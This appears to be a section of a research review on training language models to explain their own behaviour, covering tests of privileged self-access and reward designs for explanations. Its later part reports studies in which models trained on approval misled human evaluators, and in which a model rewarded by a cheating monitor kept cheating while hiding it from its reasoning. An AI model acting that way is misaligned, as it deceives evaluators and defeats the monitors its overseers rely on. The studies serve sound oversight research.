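Training a model to explain itself makes most sense if it has privileged access, meaning it can use information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. Otherwise, a developer could train any capable model to explain it. Researchers usually test for privileged access by training the target model and another model on the same data about the target. If the target explains itself better than the other model explains it, the target has privileged access.

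Li and colleagues ran this test and concluded that models have it. The table shows how well different models learned to explain Llama-3.1-8B. Both scores are out of 100. The score for features measures agreement with the reference description, and the score for whole activations measures how well the description predicts the actual activity.

| Model giving the explanation | Features | Whole activations |
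|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B beat a model almost nine times its size, but closely related models did about as well. The large model also improved greatly after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from sharing the target model's internal format rather than from being the target itself. The test is also unusual because the explainer receives the activation as an input, so a model with a different internal format is at a disadvantage even if the target has no special access to its own workings.

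Li and colleagues also found an advantage for questions about removing a hint, where the explainer reads only ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a wider range of behaviours. Each model trained on about 24,000 claims about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other. Neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, they suggest, a model may have to learn its general habits before any inside information helps, and this takes more data when the behaviours are diverse.

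In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations change along with its behaviour. They recorded how removing a cue changed Qwen3-8B's answers, then trained the model to report those changes while a penalty kept its behaviour close to the original. The behaviour still drifted a little, so the training labels for some questions were out of date. If the model had only memorized its old behaviour, its reports on those questions should match that behaviour.

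The reports mostly matched the new behaviour instead. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the reports agreed with the current model 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the reports fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one input to another, as in the interchange test, and measured the effects on both the answer and the report. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it. This suggests the model used some of the same internal states to answer and to report on its answer.

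That is good evidence for a limited kind of self-access, because the model received no new labels from which it could have learned how its behaviour had changed. It also means developers may not have to collect new explanations every time further training changes a model's behaviour. But each task had a single known cue. When Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty to their broader training, the penalty preserved the model's behaviour but didn't improve its predictions.

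The results are consistent with each other if models have some access to their own states, and if that access helps with narrow questions but adds little when the cause could be almost anything in a long conversation. Mayne and colleagues' finding that models' own explanations have a small advantage over those of other models also supports this. For now, an explanation deserves no extra credit just because the model wrote it about itself. A developer who claims otherwise should show that another model with the same training data does worse.

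### Rewarding approval and checkability

Developers have long trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards explanations for seeming good to whoever reads them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and gave evaluators a few minutes to judge each answer. The evaluators approved more of the models' answers after this training, though the answers weren't right more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems.

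Another reward is meant to make errors easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had a strong model write solutions to school math problems for a much weaker model to check. The strong model was rewarded for correct solutions that the checker accepted when it played a "helpful" role, and for wrong ones that the checker accepted when it played a "sneaky" role. The checker trained on both kinds of solution, so it learned to resist persuasive errors. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct.

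This reward requires problems with known answers. It measures whether a reader can check the solution, so the model might still have found the answer in a way the solution doesn't show. The reward improves on plain approval by training the judge on deliberate attempts to fool it.

Later work found that a model's approval can be as risky a reward as a person's. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to check another's reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught a lot of cheating when its verdict wasn't part of the reward. When they added the verdict to the reward and trained for long enough, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. The training methods of Hase and Potts and of Pres and colleagues also use models as judges, but they compare the explanation with the model's behavior, so the model loses reward whenever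 the comparison exposes a hidden cause.

The table compares these rewards by the account of explanation each most resembles. None of them directly rewards unification, although a single rule for a whole category of requests partly achieves it.

| What earns the reward | Account | What it can verify | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated rule that fits the model's behaviour (Pres and colleagues) | Covering law | That the rule fits the sampled cases | Vague rules, and rules narrowed to unrelated harms |
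| Behaviour that fits the stated rule (Pres and colleagues) | Covering law, for later decisions only | That new responses follow the rule | General caution that the rule doesn't predict |
| Reasoning that lets a simulator predict answers to changed questions (Hase and Potts) | Interventionist | The effects of the changes tried | Small gains beyond planted cues, and almost none for opposing cues |
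| Correct predictions of an edit's effect (Karvonen and colleagues) | Interventionist | The effect of a proposed edit | Someone has to think of the edit first |
| Imitation of investigators' explanations (Karvonen and colleagues) | Interventionist in form | Similarity to the example explanations | Confident false details that mislead strong simulators |
| Agreement with interpretability methods (Li and colleagues) | Mechanistic | That the model repeats the method's answer | Repeats the method's mistakes |
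| Text from which an activation can be rebuilt (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Mechanistic, for single states | That the text carries information about the activation | Nearly the same reward for mostly false text |
| Acceptance by a checker trained on deliberate errors | None of the four; rewards checkability | That the checker can tell right solutions from wrong ones | Lower accuracy, and no test of how the model found the answer |
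| Human approval | None of the four; rewards plausibility | That the reader likes the answer | More convincing errors |
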